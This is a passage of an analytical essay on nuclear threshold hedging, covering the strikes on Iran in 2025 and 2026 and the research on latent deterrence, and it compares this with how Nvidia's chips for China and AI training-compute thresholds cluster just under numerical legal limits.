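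Israeli and American policy had also changed. After October 2023 Israel became more willing to take risks. In 2024 the Biden administration urged it not to hit nuclear sites, and Israel complied rather than endanger American military aid. Trump let the attack go ahead in June 2025. Brewer considers American permission crucial, and the timing supports him, because Hezbollah and Iran's air defences were already badly weakened in October 2024, when Israel spared the nuclear sites.

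Iran misjudged how Israel and the United States might act together. According to INSS, its leaders had long believed that Israel wanted to destroy the programme but lacked the means, while the United States had the means but did not want another war. This may have been true of each country separately, but it stopped protecting Iran once Israel was willing to start a campaign that the United States would join.

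Iran's own warnings were also confusing. Different speakers said it would build a bomb if its soil was attacked, if the government's existence was threatened, or even if its nuclear facilities were threatened. Israel had already done most of these things by early 2025, and Iran had not built a weapon in response. This taught Israel that Iran might not enforce its stated limits, just as Washington had taught Pakistan about its own.

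The most likely explanation is that Iran's nuclear progress made Israel want to attack, and that weaker Iranian defences and a more permissive American president made an attack possible in June 2025. If so, Iran could not have found a safe level of progress by studying its programme alone, because the level that would trigger an attack also depended on Hezbollah's rockets in Lebanon and an American election. That level had fallen while Iran's programme advanced.

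### The war that began in February 2026

The June strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. They did not destroy the uranium enriched to 60 percent, because it lay in tunnels too deep for American bombs. INSS reports that in the following months Iran worked to restore some enrichment capability at Fordow and sped up construction at another underground site, known as Pickaxe Mountain.

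On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The opening strikes killed Khamenei and many other senior officials, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). Preventing an Iranian nuclear weapon was one stated aim, but Brewer describes a campaign meant to topple the government and destroy its conventional forces. He attributes the campaign to Iran's weakness, the widespread protests of early 2026 and concern that Iran was rebuilding its military.

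The second attack is hard to explain as punishment for getting too close to a bomb, because Iran was further from one in February 2026 than in June 2025, and the attack was larger. Uncertainty may have made an attack more likely, since nobody outside Iran could account for the 60 percent uranium. In Bas and Coe's model, an enforcer that gets no news becomes more suspicious over time. Fuhrmann's third kind of deterrence, in which the enemy holds back because a bomb might already exist, did not protect Iran.

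Iran also fought with less restraint in 2026 than in 2024, when it limited its attacks to avoid a bigger war. With the government's survival at stake, it struck American bases and energy plants around the Gulf and took control of the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. An enforcer that attacks to remove a government can't expect the restraint its target showed when only a few sites were in danger.

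### What inspectors can no longer see

A temporary ceasefire began in April 2026 and the two governments signed a memorandum in June, but the war has not ended. On 7 December ABC News reported that talks had stalled. The two sides were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than in the early weeks, and the United States was blockading Iranian ports. A month earlier Trump had called renewed American attacks "highly unlikely" if Iran made progress in the talks (Salem, 2026, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*).

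Iran has not let inspectors back into any of the sites bombed in June 2025. Further strikes hit some nuclear facilities in the 2026 war, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that the IAEA inspected only the undamaged power station at Bushehr in the quarter before its Board's November meeting. On 7 December, Iranian state broadcaster Press TV quoted Eslami as saying that the agency had no inspectors in the country (*IAEA has no inspectors in Iran*, 2026). He also said that the new leader had not authorised talks and that Iran had the expertise to rebuild.

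The IAEA's chief, Rafael Grossi, said in March 2026 that he believed much of the 60 percent uranium was in the Isfahan tunnels, but the agency can't check this. It also doesn't know the location of the plant that Iran declared on 12 June 2025, or whether the plant contains any nuclear material. In a report seen by Reuters in November, the agency said it was "increasingly concerned" about the plant.

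Before the strikes, inspectors knew to within a few kilograms how much uranium Iran had. Breakout estimates now depend on guesses about how much of that uranium Iran can reach and how many centrifuges it has left. INSS thinks at least several hundred advanced centrifuges survive, and even a few hundred could matter if Iran can reach the 60 percent uranium. The bombing greatly reduced Iran's nuclear capability, but it also ended the measurements that any limit short of a ban would depend on.

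### The argument in Tehran about building a bomb

Khamenei had long held that Islam forbids nuclear weapons and that the ability to make them protected Iran well enough. The strikes discredited his belief that this ability was sufficient protection, and his death weakened the religious prohibition. INSS judges that his son and successor, Mojtaba Khamenei, is not necessarily committed to stopping at the threshold. Its August 2026 study collects the arguments that Iranian officials and commentators have made in public.

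Supporters of a bomb say that Iran has suffered the consequences of building one without gaining the protection. Ali Shamkhani, a former defence minister, said in October 2025 that he would favour building a bomb if he could return to the 1990s. The member of parliament Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani argued after the second war that Iran had already suffered the consequences and should go on to build a bomb. Mostafa Najafi, a commentator close to the Revolutionary Guards, argued more generally that a state that could build a bomb but hasn't done so gives its enemies a reason to attack without deterring them.

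They also compare Libya with North Korea. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, and rebels with Western air support overthrew its leader in 2011. North Korea has nuclear weapons, and nobody has invaded it.

Opponents of building a bomb doubt that it would deter much. Mohammad-Reza Naqdi, a senior Revolutionary Guards adviser, listed ten cases of attacks on countries with nuclear weapons or on their forces, including Ukraine's on Russia and the Palestinians' on Israel. INSS reasonably replies that even if a bomb doesn't prevent smaller attacks, it may still deter an attempt to overthrow the government, which is the kind of attack Iran suffered in 2026.

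A better objection is that Iran has too little 60 percent uranium for real deterrence. Ariabarzan Mohammadi, a professor at the University of Tehran, said that this would take at least thirty bombs and ten tests. Iran's whole stock would supply about a third of that. Others point out that Iran cannot ensure that a small arsenal would survive a first strike.

The hardest problem for supporters of a bomb is how to build one from Iran's present position. Even before the wars, the scholar Jalil Bayat warned that the attempt itself might provoke an attack. Israel and the United States have since shown that they can gather intelligence on the programme and will use force. Abdolrasool Divsallar, a researcher at the UN's disarmament institute, argued in September 2025 that Iran lacked what it would need while building a bomb, including forces strong enough to gain time, allies willing to help and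 good intelligence about what would make Israel attack. He therefore thought a change of doctrine unlikely. He was speaking before the second war and Khamenei's death.

Since the spring some Iranians have argued that the Strait of Hormuz is a better deterrent than a bomb. Mohsen Rezaei, an adviser to the leader, said it was worth more than "dozens of atomic bombs". The war proved that Iran can disrupt the oil trade without crossing any nuclear limit. But Iran had threatened for decades to close the strait, and this did not prevent the attack in February. At best, the threat will deter the next attack because Iran's enemies now take it more seriously.

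Calls for a bomb have grown louder since October. Sharifi wrote in *Influential Iranian Officials Openly Call For A Nuclear Bomb* (2026) that Khamenei's death had weakened the political taboo, even if it had not cancelled his ruling. In November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the leader, called for a review of defence doctrine and NPT membership, according to *Iran's Assembly of Experts Raises Prospect of NPT Withdrawal* (Novak, 2026), an article on a website hostile to the government. Later that month a senior general said that religious rulings on nuclear weapons could change, Goldberg reported in *Could Iran legalize nuclear bombs?* (2026).

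Libnanews' *Iran : les appels à la bombe défient la doctrine* (2026) points out that Iran has not announced a decision to build a bomb. Isfahani (2026), in *Iran’s ayatollah pushes the nuclear limits*, sees a government racing towards both a bomb and longer-range missiles. Public calls for a bomb are weak evidence of a race to build one. Officials also talked about a bomb in April 2024, when they wanted to deter an attack, and said less as the danger grew. A government that had secretly decided to build one would have good reason to keep its officials quiet.

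### Opposite lessons for other governments

The argument for building a weapon rests on the contrast between Iran and North Korea. If a state that stops at the threshold still faces sanctions, sabotage and then war, as Iran did, stopping seems to give it little protection. But the Iranian newspaper Shargh warned the government against imitating North Korea, pointing out that Iran is in a volatile region, in direct conflict with Israel and poor at keeping secrets. North Korea also had Seoul within range of its artillery while it was building its first weapons. A state without similar protection would have to pass through the same dangerous period as Iran, between the threshold and a finished weapon, facing enforcers that have twice used force.

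The opposite lesson is to stop much further short of a weapon. Brewer finds that Iran became less secure as its capability grew, so a smaller programme might have served it better. A state with a modest stock of low-enriched uranium and no weapon-related work gives an enemy less to fear and can promise restraint more convincingly. But Iran had roughly this programme in 2018, with inspectors confirming it, when the United States restored sanctions. A government considering such restraint therefore has to judge whether its enemies would reward it.

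Which lesson is sounder depends on who would try to stop the programme. Brewer expects some future hedging states to be American allies, which Washington would try to stop with pressure over trade and military protection rather than bombs. South Korean politicians who want a nuclear option therefore have less to learn from the raids on Natanz than Saudi Arabia or Turkey might. In September 2025 Saudi Arabia signed a mutual defence pact with Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons. If the pact includes nuclear protection, which the two governments have left unclear, Saudi Arabia could gain some of a bomb's deterrent value without building centrifuges.

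## What studies of many states find about latency and attack

Iran is one country in an unusually dangerous region, so its experience may not be typical. Political scientists have compared dozens of countries over several decades to see whether nuclear latency makes a state safer. Their findings conflict, and few have asked whether states stop just below the point that would bring an attack.

### Whether latent states face fewer threats

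In 2015 Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach published a list of every enrichment and reprocessing plant they could find from 1939 to 2012, including small laboratories. The list included 241 plants in 31 countries, and ten of those countries went on to build nuclear weapons. Earlier researchers had mostly inferred latency from indirect signs, such as steel production or a few years' experience with a research reactor. One such index gave Colombia and Thailand the highest possible score for 2001, although neither could make fissile material.

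Fuhrmann and Tkach examined pairs of countries for each year from 1945 to 2000 to see whether one had started a militarized dispute with the other. With other factors held at their averages, a dispute was nearly 40 percent less likely if the target was latent. The result held when they controlled for active weapons programmes, which by themselves made no difference to a country's chance of becoming a target. They called their findings "far from definitive" and did not claim that latency caused the difference.

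A militarized dispute can be very minor. The standard dataset of such disputes includes a 2006 incident in which Russian military planes briefly entered Japanese airspace. A latent state could have fewer such incidents and still be more likely to have its reactor bombed.

Mehta and Whitlark, in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (2017), looked at a wider range of outcomes and concluded that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". In their analysis, latent states were no less likely to be targeted in disputes and no better at extracting concessions, but more likely to face American economic sanctions.

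### How an unbuilt bomb might deter

Fuhrmann's later work tries to explain when latency protects a state. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, a chapter of his 2024 book, describes the three ways a state like Iran can try to deter an attack. Deterrence by proliferation means threatening to build a bomb, as the Yugoslav general Ivan Kukoč did in 1977, when his country had a small reprocessing laboratory. Deterrence by delayed attack means threatening to build a bomb and then use it. Deterrence by doubt means leaving the enemy unsure whether a bomb already exists. For example, before the ground war of 1991, the American commander, Norman Schwarzkopf, worried that Iraq might have a nuclear device.

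All three approaches have weaknesses that an ordinary nuclear threat doesn't. A state needs time to build a bomb, so the attacker may win the war or destroy the programme first. Building one would also bring sanctions and isolation, so the enemy may not believe the threat. Hinting at a bomb may also provoke the attack it was supposed to prevent.

The three conditions in Fuhrmann's theory are meant to reduce these problems. The ability to make fissile material shortens the delay considerably. Only seven of the 18 countries that tried to develop centrifuges succeeded, and they took an average of ten years to reach a first demonstration plant. But this ability deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it. High stakes make the threat believable, whereas nobody expects Japan to build a bomb over an airspace violation.

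The remaining condition, which Fuhrmann calls restraint, is that the leadership has not firmly decided to build a weapon. Deterrence by proliferation requires restraint, because an enemy that expects the state to build a bomb anyway has no reason to hold back. But restraint weakens deterrence by doubt, because an enemy convinced of a state's peaceful intentions won't suspect that it has a hidden bomb.

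In a talk on his book *Influence Without Arms*, Fuhrmann (2024) describes a test of the theory based on about 250 sites in 33 countries. He measured how similarly pairs of rivals voted at the United Nations between 1946 and 2010, before and after one of them acquired enrichment or reprocessing capability, and used matching and weighting to compare them with similar pairs. The rivals' positions became 8 to 12 percent more alike if the new latent state had a restrained programme, and stayed closer for at least six years, but became 10 to 32 percent less alike if it was racing for a bomb. Restrained latent states also had fewer international crises, while racing for a bomb brought a significant risk of preventive attack.

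UN votes are very different from decisions about air strikes. The coding of restraint is a bigger problem, because Fuhrmann recorded what each government was actually doing, while its enemies act on what they believe it is doing. He acknowledges this, noting that officials in the same country often disagree about another country's intentions, and he treats the statistics as secondary to his case studies.

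In *Leveraging Latency* (2023), Tristan Volpe examines a different use of latency, extracting concessions. He argues that a state has the most leverage when it has just become able to make fissile material. A state with less capability can't credibly threaten to build a bomb, and one with much more can't credibly promise to stop. In *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons* (2025), Fuhrmann partly disagrees. He thinks being closer to a bomb helps a state deter attack, provided it can reassure others that it isn't about to build one. Both accept that reassurance is needed, but Volpe is more doubtful that an advanced state can provide it. Fuhrmann thinks it can, for example by accepting treaty commitments and avoiding work on explosives.

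### When states attack nuclear plants

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected all the cases they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear facilities in a country without nuclear weapons. States were more likely to do so when they had fought the target before, when the target was highly autocratic, and when the two countries' foreign policies were far apart. Fear of retaliation and of international condemnation did not seem to deter them.

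The three factors describe the relationship between the countries and the target's type of government, and a state cannot change either by stopping at a particular stage of its programme. If these factors matter most, the safe level of capability is very low for an autocracy that has a violent history with its neighbour, and there may not be one.

Some individual cases fit poorly with the finding that the likely consequences of an attack don't deter attackers. Fuhrmann recounts in his own survey that Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, approved plans to bomb the Pakistani enrichment plant at Kahuta but cancelled the raid at the last minute. Indian officials feared that "the international community would condemn us". The United States decided not to bomb Chinese nuclear plants in the early 1960s partly because of the likely military consequences. The mismatch may arise because the statistical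 study counts attacks that were only considered as well as those that were carried out. Fear of the consequences may not stop a government from planning an attack, but it may stop the government from carrying one out, which matters more to a hedging state.

Many of the recorded attacks also took place during wars that had started for other reasons. Good Authority, a political science website, lists Allied strikes in the Second World War, strikes in the Iran–Iraq War and the bombing of Iraq in 1991 among the cases in the dataset. Iraq bombed Iran's unfinished power station at Bushehr several times in the 1980s as part of a campaign against economic and industrial targets. Iran could hardly have avoided those raids by keeping its nuclear programme smaller.

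### Why the findings conflict

Researchers roughly agree on how many countries have been latent. Fuhrmann and Tkach counted 31, Whitlark and Mehta counted 32 in *Hedging Our Bets* (2019), and Fuhrmann later counted 33. But these totals don't distinguish degrees of latency, so Yugoslavia's laboratory counts the same as Japan's industrial plants. Fuhrmann and Tkach point out that only Argentina, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the Netherlands meet a stricter definition that requires large production plants. A study in which most latent states have only a laboratory may find little deterrence even if large plants deter well.

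In *Introducing ν-CLEAR*, Smith and Spaniel (2018) estimate each country's nuclear proficiency from several observed indicators, rather than using the yes-or-no coding, and measure how uncertain each estimate is. The estimates don't show how close a country is to triggering intervention, because the trigger depends on the enforcer.

Attacks are rare, which is another difficulty. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* counts only 18 cases from 1942 to 2000 in which a country seriously considered a preventive attack on nuclear plants. With so few cases, adding or recoding two or three can change a study's result.

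Selection is the hardest problem to fix, because states that expect to be attacked may never build anything. Suppose that 20 states would like an enrichment plant and ten of them have an enemy that would bomb it. Nine of those ten give up the idea, and the tenth builds a plant and is bombed. The other ten all build plants safely. A researcher would find 11 latent states and one attack, and might conclude that latency carries a risk of about 9 percent, even though the risk for the nine states that gave up would have been 100 percent.

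Selection effects can also make enforcement look weaker than it is. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) covers the years 1950 to 2000 and includes case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. It argues that since the late 1970s, the only governments to seek the bomb and incur sanctions have been inward-looking and insulated from outside pressure. Those governments were the least likely to give in, so sanctions seem to fail more often than they do. If threats of attack work the same way, the states that go ahead are the ones hardest to frighten, and the data leave out those that were deterred.

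### What the attacks on Iran add

Fuhrmann's data on enrichment and reprocessing end in 2012, so they leave out the attacks of 2025 and 2026. Brewer's *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, the main retest since then, studies Iran and finds that deterrence failed even though Iran arguably met Fuhrmann's conditions.

Some points in Fuhrmann's assessment of April 2025, two months before the first attack, have held up better than others. He warned that some American and Israeli officials thought Iran was bent on building a bomb. He wrote that this belief ruled out deterrence by proliferation and encouraged calls for a preventive attack. He also thought Iran could still deter by delayed attack or doubt if it convinced its enemies that enough of its programme would survive a first strike. Much of Iran's enriched uranium apparently did survive in June 2025, and Israel and the United States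 attacked again in February 2026.

*The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* also suggests that once a state has working enrichment or reprocessing plants, it may be too late to attack them without unacceptable consequences, because the plants are usually scattered and bombing them could spread radioactive material. That argument is harder to reconcile with the Israeli and American bombing of three working enrichment plants. The radiation risk applies mainly to reactors, so it gave less protection to a programme built on centrifuges.

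Mehta and Whitlark predicted in 2017 that latency was more likely to harm Iran's economy and security than to help them. That now looks right, but one case isn't enough to show that the same is true of other states, especially since Iran had been in conflict with both attackers for decades.

### Whether states gather just below a trigger

In a note on Fuhrmann's book, the Norwegian researcher Sverre Lodgaard gives the number of countries whose programmes reached each stage between 1939 and 2012:

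| Highest stage reached | Countries |
| --- | --- |
| Partial latency: gram quantities of fissile material in a laboratory | 13 |
| Full latency: enough fissile material for at least one bomb | 10 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 |

A further 38 countries had built a research reactor but never tried to enrich or reprocess, according to Fuhrmann and Tkach's slightly earlier count.

States don't obviously cluster just short of a bomb. Of the 20 countries that became able to make enough material for one (full latency), half stopped there and half built weapons, while another 13 never got beyond the laboratory stage. But these numbers don't rule out clustering, because the point that would trigger intervention differed from state to state, as it did for Japan and Taiwan. Full latency is also a very broad category that includes both the Netherlands and Iran.

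Knowing how long states spent at each stage would help to separate those that settled there from those passing through. Even a country racing for a bomb is latent for years, because producing significant quantities of fissile material takes about ten years on average. Of the 31 countries that had enrichment or reprocessing plants at some point, 22 were operating them in 1987, including the nuclear-armed states. The other nine had closed theirs or not yet opened them.

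Some countries have been latent for a long time without building a bomb, such as Japan, which has reprocessed fuel since the 1970s. Others have closed their plants, including Belgium, which ran a pilot reprocessing plant from 1966 to 1974. Fuhrmann thinks that in the early 1980s Belgium could still have built a bomb about as fast as Argentina, which had an active programme, but only Argentina worried other governments. An enforcer may therefore react more to what a state is doing now than to how quickly it could build a weapon.

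A better test for clustering would use a finer measure, such as breakout time or kilograms of material, and compare it with the trigger each state faced. There are only about ten fully latent states, too few to show clustering convincingly, so it is more useful to check whether a single country adjusts its programme when its limit or penalty changes. A state held back by a trigger should also have spare capacity that it chooses not to use, as Iran did in 2013. Records of leaders discussing the limit would be better evidence still, but governments rarely release them while the programme matters.

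### Other reasons for stopping short

A state can stop in the same place for reasons unrelated to an enforcer, and some of these leave traces that a researcher can look for:

| Reason for stopping | What should make the programme change |
| --- | --- |
| Fear of attack or punishment | A new limit, or a stronger or weaker enforcer |
| Technical failure | Foreign help or a breakthrough |
| Cost | More money, or a cheaper method |
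| Domestic division | A new government |
| Lack of interest in a bomb | A change in energy needs, or a new enemy |
| Bargaining value | A deal that buys out the capability |

Technical failure is common. Eleven of the 18 countries that tried to develop centrifuges did not succeed, and from outside some of them could have looked as if they were holding back. Cost matters too, since building the weapons is only the first expense. The United States spent $5.5 trillion on its nuclear forces between 1940 and 1996.

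Domestic division is harder to distinguish from hedging, because a government that can't agree on whether to build a bomb may keep the option open as a compromise. The Netherlands has large enrichment plants but no known weapons programme, probably because it isn't interested in having a bomb.

The most awkward alternative explanation is that states stop for bargaining value. If Volpe is right, a state has reason to stop once it can make fissile material, even if nobody would ever attack it. Brazilian officials wrote in a secret 1978 document that latency increased the country's "political, economic bargaining power". In 1973 Spain gave Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, a study showing that it could build a bomb quickly. Fuhrmann interprets this as a request for more American protection. States that cluster at this stage may therefore be there for leverage, and might stay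 there even if the threat of attack were removed.

Fuhrmann's case histories suggest that fear of triggering intervention seldom stops a state that has already decided to build a bomb. He says that few countries have firmly decided to build one and then failed, and that most of those that seemed to turn back had been hedging all along. Iraq was an exception, and stopping it took a war and intrusive inspections. If this is right, enforcers mainly influence governments that haven't made up their minds. Fuhrmann (2024), in *Causes of Nuclear Latency*, examines 22 cases to find out why states acquired the technology. A similar study of why they stopped where they did would test threshold hedging more directly.

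## Computer chips and AI models under numerical limits

AI provides two more cases to check for clustering, both with published numerical limits. Since 2022 the United States has limited the AI chips that companies may sell to China, and Nvidia, the largest maker of such chips, has designed several to fit just under the limits. Since 2025 the European Union has placed extra duties on developers whose models exceed a set amount of training compute, and leading developers have gone far past that amount.

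### The chips Nvidia made for China

Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips working together. Their usefulness depends largely on three speeds: how many calculations each chip performs per second, how fast it exchanges data with other chips (interconnect speed), and how fast it reads its own memory (memory bandwidth). In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that runs export controls, began requiring a licence to sell China any chip that reached its limits on both calculation speed and interconnect speed. The interconnect limit was 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s).

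Nvidia's A100 reached both limits. Within weeks the company was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processor but an interconnect speed of 400 GB/s. In March 2023 it did the same with its newer H100 and called the result the H800. Nvidia didn't have to slow the processors, because a chip needed a licence only if it reached both limits. Intel adapted its Gaudi 2 chip for China in a similar way, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China*.

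In October 2023 BIS dropped the interconnect limit and began to measure processing performance and performance density. Processing performance is how many trillion operations the chip performs per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Performance density is processing performance divided by the chip's area. The new limits ended sales of the A800 and H800.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, performs 296 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its score is 296 × 8 = 2,368. Controls began at 2,400 for a chip of its density, which left Nvidia a margin of just over 1 percent. Iran stayed about a fifth below Netanyahu's limit. Nvidia knew the exact limit and could set the chip's speed exactly, so a wider margin would only have made the chip worse.

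The H20 has about 15 percent of the H100's processing performance, but it reads its memory faster. Memory speed matters most for inference, which means running a model after training, because the chip repeatedly fetches the model's parameters as the model generates an answer. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank that favours tighter controls, calculated in 2025 that the H20 was 20 percent faster at inference than the banned H100. This was displacement, because Nvidia reduced the processing performance that BIS measured and improved the memory speed, which BIS didn't measure, just as inference was becoming more important to AI development.

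In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned that if companies redesigned a chip around a limit in a way that let China do AI, she would put it under export controls the next day. The H20 stayed on sale in China until April 2025. By then ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million H20s, worth more than $16 billion, according to IFP.

### Licences, fees and overseas data centres

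In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Four months later the administration agreed to grant licences in return for 15 percent of the revenue. The Chinese government then blocked imports of the chip and told companies to buy Chinese ones. In December, President Trump approved sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing performance, in return for a 25 percent payment. The US government was now earning money from the sales it was limiting, a mild version of the dependence that kept Washington from punishing Pakistan in the 1980s.

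BIS put the H200 decision into a rule in January 2026. Chinese buyers could apply for chips with a performance score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes per second. The rule also capped sales to China at half the volume sold in the United States. The year before, IFP had proposed adding a limit on memory bandwidth because the H20 had shown how capable a chip with low processing performance and fast memory could be.

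The H200 scores about 15,800, well under the new limit. AMD's MI325X scores about 20,900, just under it, but AMD was selling that chip before the rule existed, so BIS probably set the limit to fit chips that companies already made. A score just under a limit is therefore weak evidence by itself that a chip was designed to fit. The A800 and H800 are better evidence, because in each case Nvidia took an existing chip and reduced the one quantity that would have made it need a licence.

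The latest rule, in force since 19 November 2026, covers computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. BIS (2026) said it was meant to stop companies from getting around the chip limits through data centres in other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that gives Chinese companies access to chips with a combined performance score above 12 million, or about 760 H200s. Data centres that share work as a single system count as one, which makes it harder to stay under the limit by spreading chips across several buildings.

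| Rule | Limit | Product | Delay before the limit moved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2022 | Interconnect speed of 600 GB/s | A800 and H800, at 400 GB/s | 12 months |
| October 2023 | Performance score of 2,400, at the H20's density | H20, at 2,368 | 18 months |
| April 2025 | Licence needed for the H20 | None | 4 months |
| August 2025 | H20 licences for 15 percent of revenue | H20 | 5 months |
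| January 2026 | Score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 TB/s, with a licence | H200, at about 15,800 and 4.8 TB/s | 10 months until BIS added the data-centre limit |
| November 2026 | Combined score of 12 million per data centre or linked group | Too early to tell | In force |

BIS twice tightened its limits after Nvidia had designed a chip to fit them, but it took a year or more each time, which gave Chinese buyers time to stock up. The H800, for instance, was on the market for nearly seven months before BIS stopped its sale. Since August 2025, most changes to the chip limits have loosened them, so Nvidia has had less need to design special chips for China.

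### What Chinese developers did with the permitted chips

The best-known result came from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that trained its V3 and R1 models largely on H800s and H20s, according to IFP. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800s for V3, and it organised the training to get around their slow interconnects. R1 was released in January 2025, about a month after the full version of OpenAI's o1, and roughly matched it on mathematics and coding tests.

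The limits still had some effect. DeepSeek's chief executive said money was not the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". IFP thinks Chinese companies would have advanced much faster with unrestricted chips, which is plausible but hard to check. Smugglers brought an estimated 140,000 advanced chips into China in 2024, so permitted chips don't account for all of the country's progress.

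A limit on each chip can't by itself control how much computing power a buyer assembles. A separate American rule bars exporting the H20 for use in Chinese supercomputers above a certain size, but some of the permitted chips may have ended up in them anyway. IFP calculated that buyers would have to spread the 1.3 million H20s over about 500 data centres to comply, which it thought unlikely. It also thought DeepSeek and Tencent had probably already broken the rule.

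### Limits on training compute in present law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. Ten thousand H100 chips would need about a month to do that many operations. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, the developer must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. The developer can also try to show that its model doesn't pose systemic risk.

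These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information three weeks after those powers took effect.

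American rules have used a figure ten times higher. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, until Trump revoked it in January 2025. Earlier that month, Biden's administration had issued the AI Diffusion Rule, an export rule that used the same figure to identify models subject to controls. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally withdrew most of it in November 2026. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

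None of these laws bans training a larger model, although some proposed treaties would. A developer that uses more than 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations to train a model takes on more duties, whereas a chipmaker whose chip exceeds an export limit can't legally sell it to China without a licence.

### How economists look for clustering

Economists have studied clustering, which they call bunching, mostly in taxes and benefits. If the tax bill jumps at a certain income, some people will report slightly less than that amount. To find out how many, a researcher counts taxpayers in narrow income bands and fits a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bands near the jump. The researcher then uses the curve to estimate how many people would have been in those bands without the jump.

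The same method would work for AI models. In this example the numbers are invented and the limit is 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10 on the scale used here:

| Training compute (10²⁴ FLOP) | Models observed | Models the curve predicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 to 8 | 18 | 18 |
| 8 to 9 | 17 | 16 |
| 9 to 10 | 25 | 14 |
| 10 to 11 | 3 | 12 |
| 11 to 12 | 8 | 11 |
| 12 to 13 | 10 | 10 |

There are 12 more models than expected just below the limit and 12 fewer just above it. The simplest explanation is that the developers of 12 models used slightly less compute than they had planned. The shortfall above the limit is as important to this explanation as the surplus below it, because a surplus alone could have another cause, such as a popular size of computing cluster.

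The researcher also has to decide how wide a range the limit affects. *Causal Inference under Threshold Manipulation* (2025) uses a range of 10,000 on either side of each threshold in its data, then checks that the estimated bunching has faded to almost nothing at the edges. The researcher can also check the same range before the limit existed. Round numbers can also create false clusters. Inflection AI announced in November 2023 that it had trained its Inflection-2 model with about 10²⁵ FLOP, the same figure as the EU's threshold, but EU negotiators reached their final agreement on the AI Act only the following month.

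### How many models exceed the limits

No published study appears to have tested AI models for clustering at either limit. The closest to a suitable dataset is from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development. It identified 33 models that developers probably trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, and 22 that probably fell below that figure but may have reached it. The list ends around mid-2025, so the number is higher now.

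Epoch AI gives numerical estimates for 25 of the 33. Six are between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10²⁵ and another three are below 2 × 10²⁵, so there is no obvious gap just above the limit. But this is weak evidence of how developers respond to the law, because the list ends before the EU duties began and leaves out most models below the limit, where any surplus would be.

Two of the 25 estimates exceed 10²⁶. Epoch AI puts xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶ and, much more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁶.

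*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) counted about 30 models above 10²⁵ and two above 10²⁶ in April 2025. It forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) separately projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, with 10 in its most conservative scenario and 80 in its most aggressive. This projection is the closest available guide to the present number, but it is a forecast from May 2025, not a count.

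Epoch AI's projection could in principle serve as the smooth curve, because none of its main inputs is a legal limit. If far fewer models than projected appeared just above 10²⁶, that would hint at clustering below it. But the projection's range is much too wide for a shortfall of a few models to stand out.

### Why estimates could hide a cluster

A developer can calculate its own training compute by multiplying the number of chips it used, the training time in seconds, each chip's top speed, and the share of that speed achieved in practice. *Thomson* (2026), a report on models made by further training of existing ones, puts its larger model at 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP, using shares measured during training. Assuming 30 percent throughout, which it calls conservative, would have given less than half that figure. Both figures are far below the EU limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, so the difference had no legal effect,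 but for a model near the limit it could determine which side the model was on.

Outsiders usually don't have these four numbers. For many of the models on its list, Epoch AI estimated compute from test scores instead. When it tried this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, for example, took 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, but the estimate from its test scores was 1.5 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU limit. With errors of that size, a cluster of models at 9.5 × 10²⁴ would appear scattered from about 4 × 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²⁵ and would no longer be visible as a cluster.

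The EU has better information but can't fully check it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that no government has an independent technical way to verify the figures developers report. Developers must notify the Commission only about models above 10²⁵ FLOP, so notifications alone can't show how many models fall below the limit. The AI Office can also request training-compute records for many smaller models, and it is probably the only body that could run the test properly.

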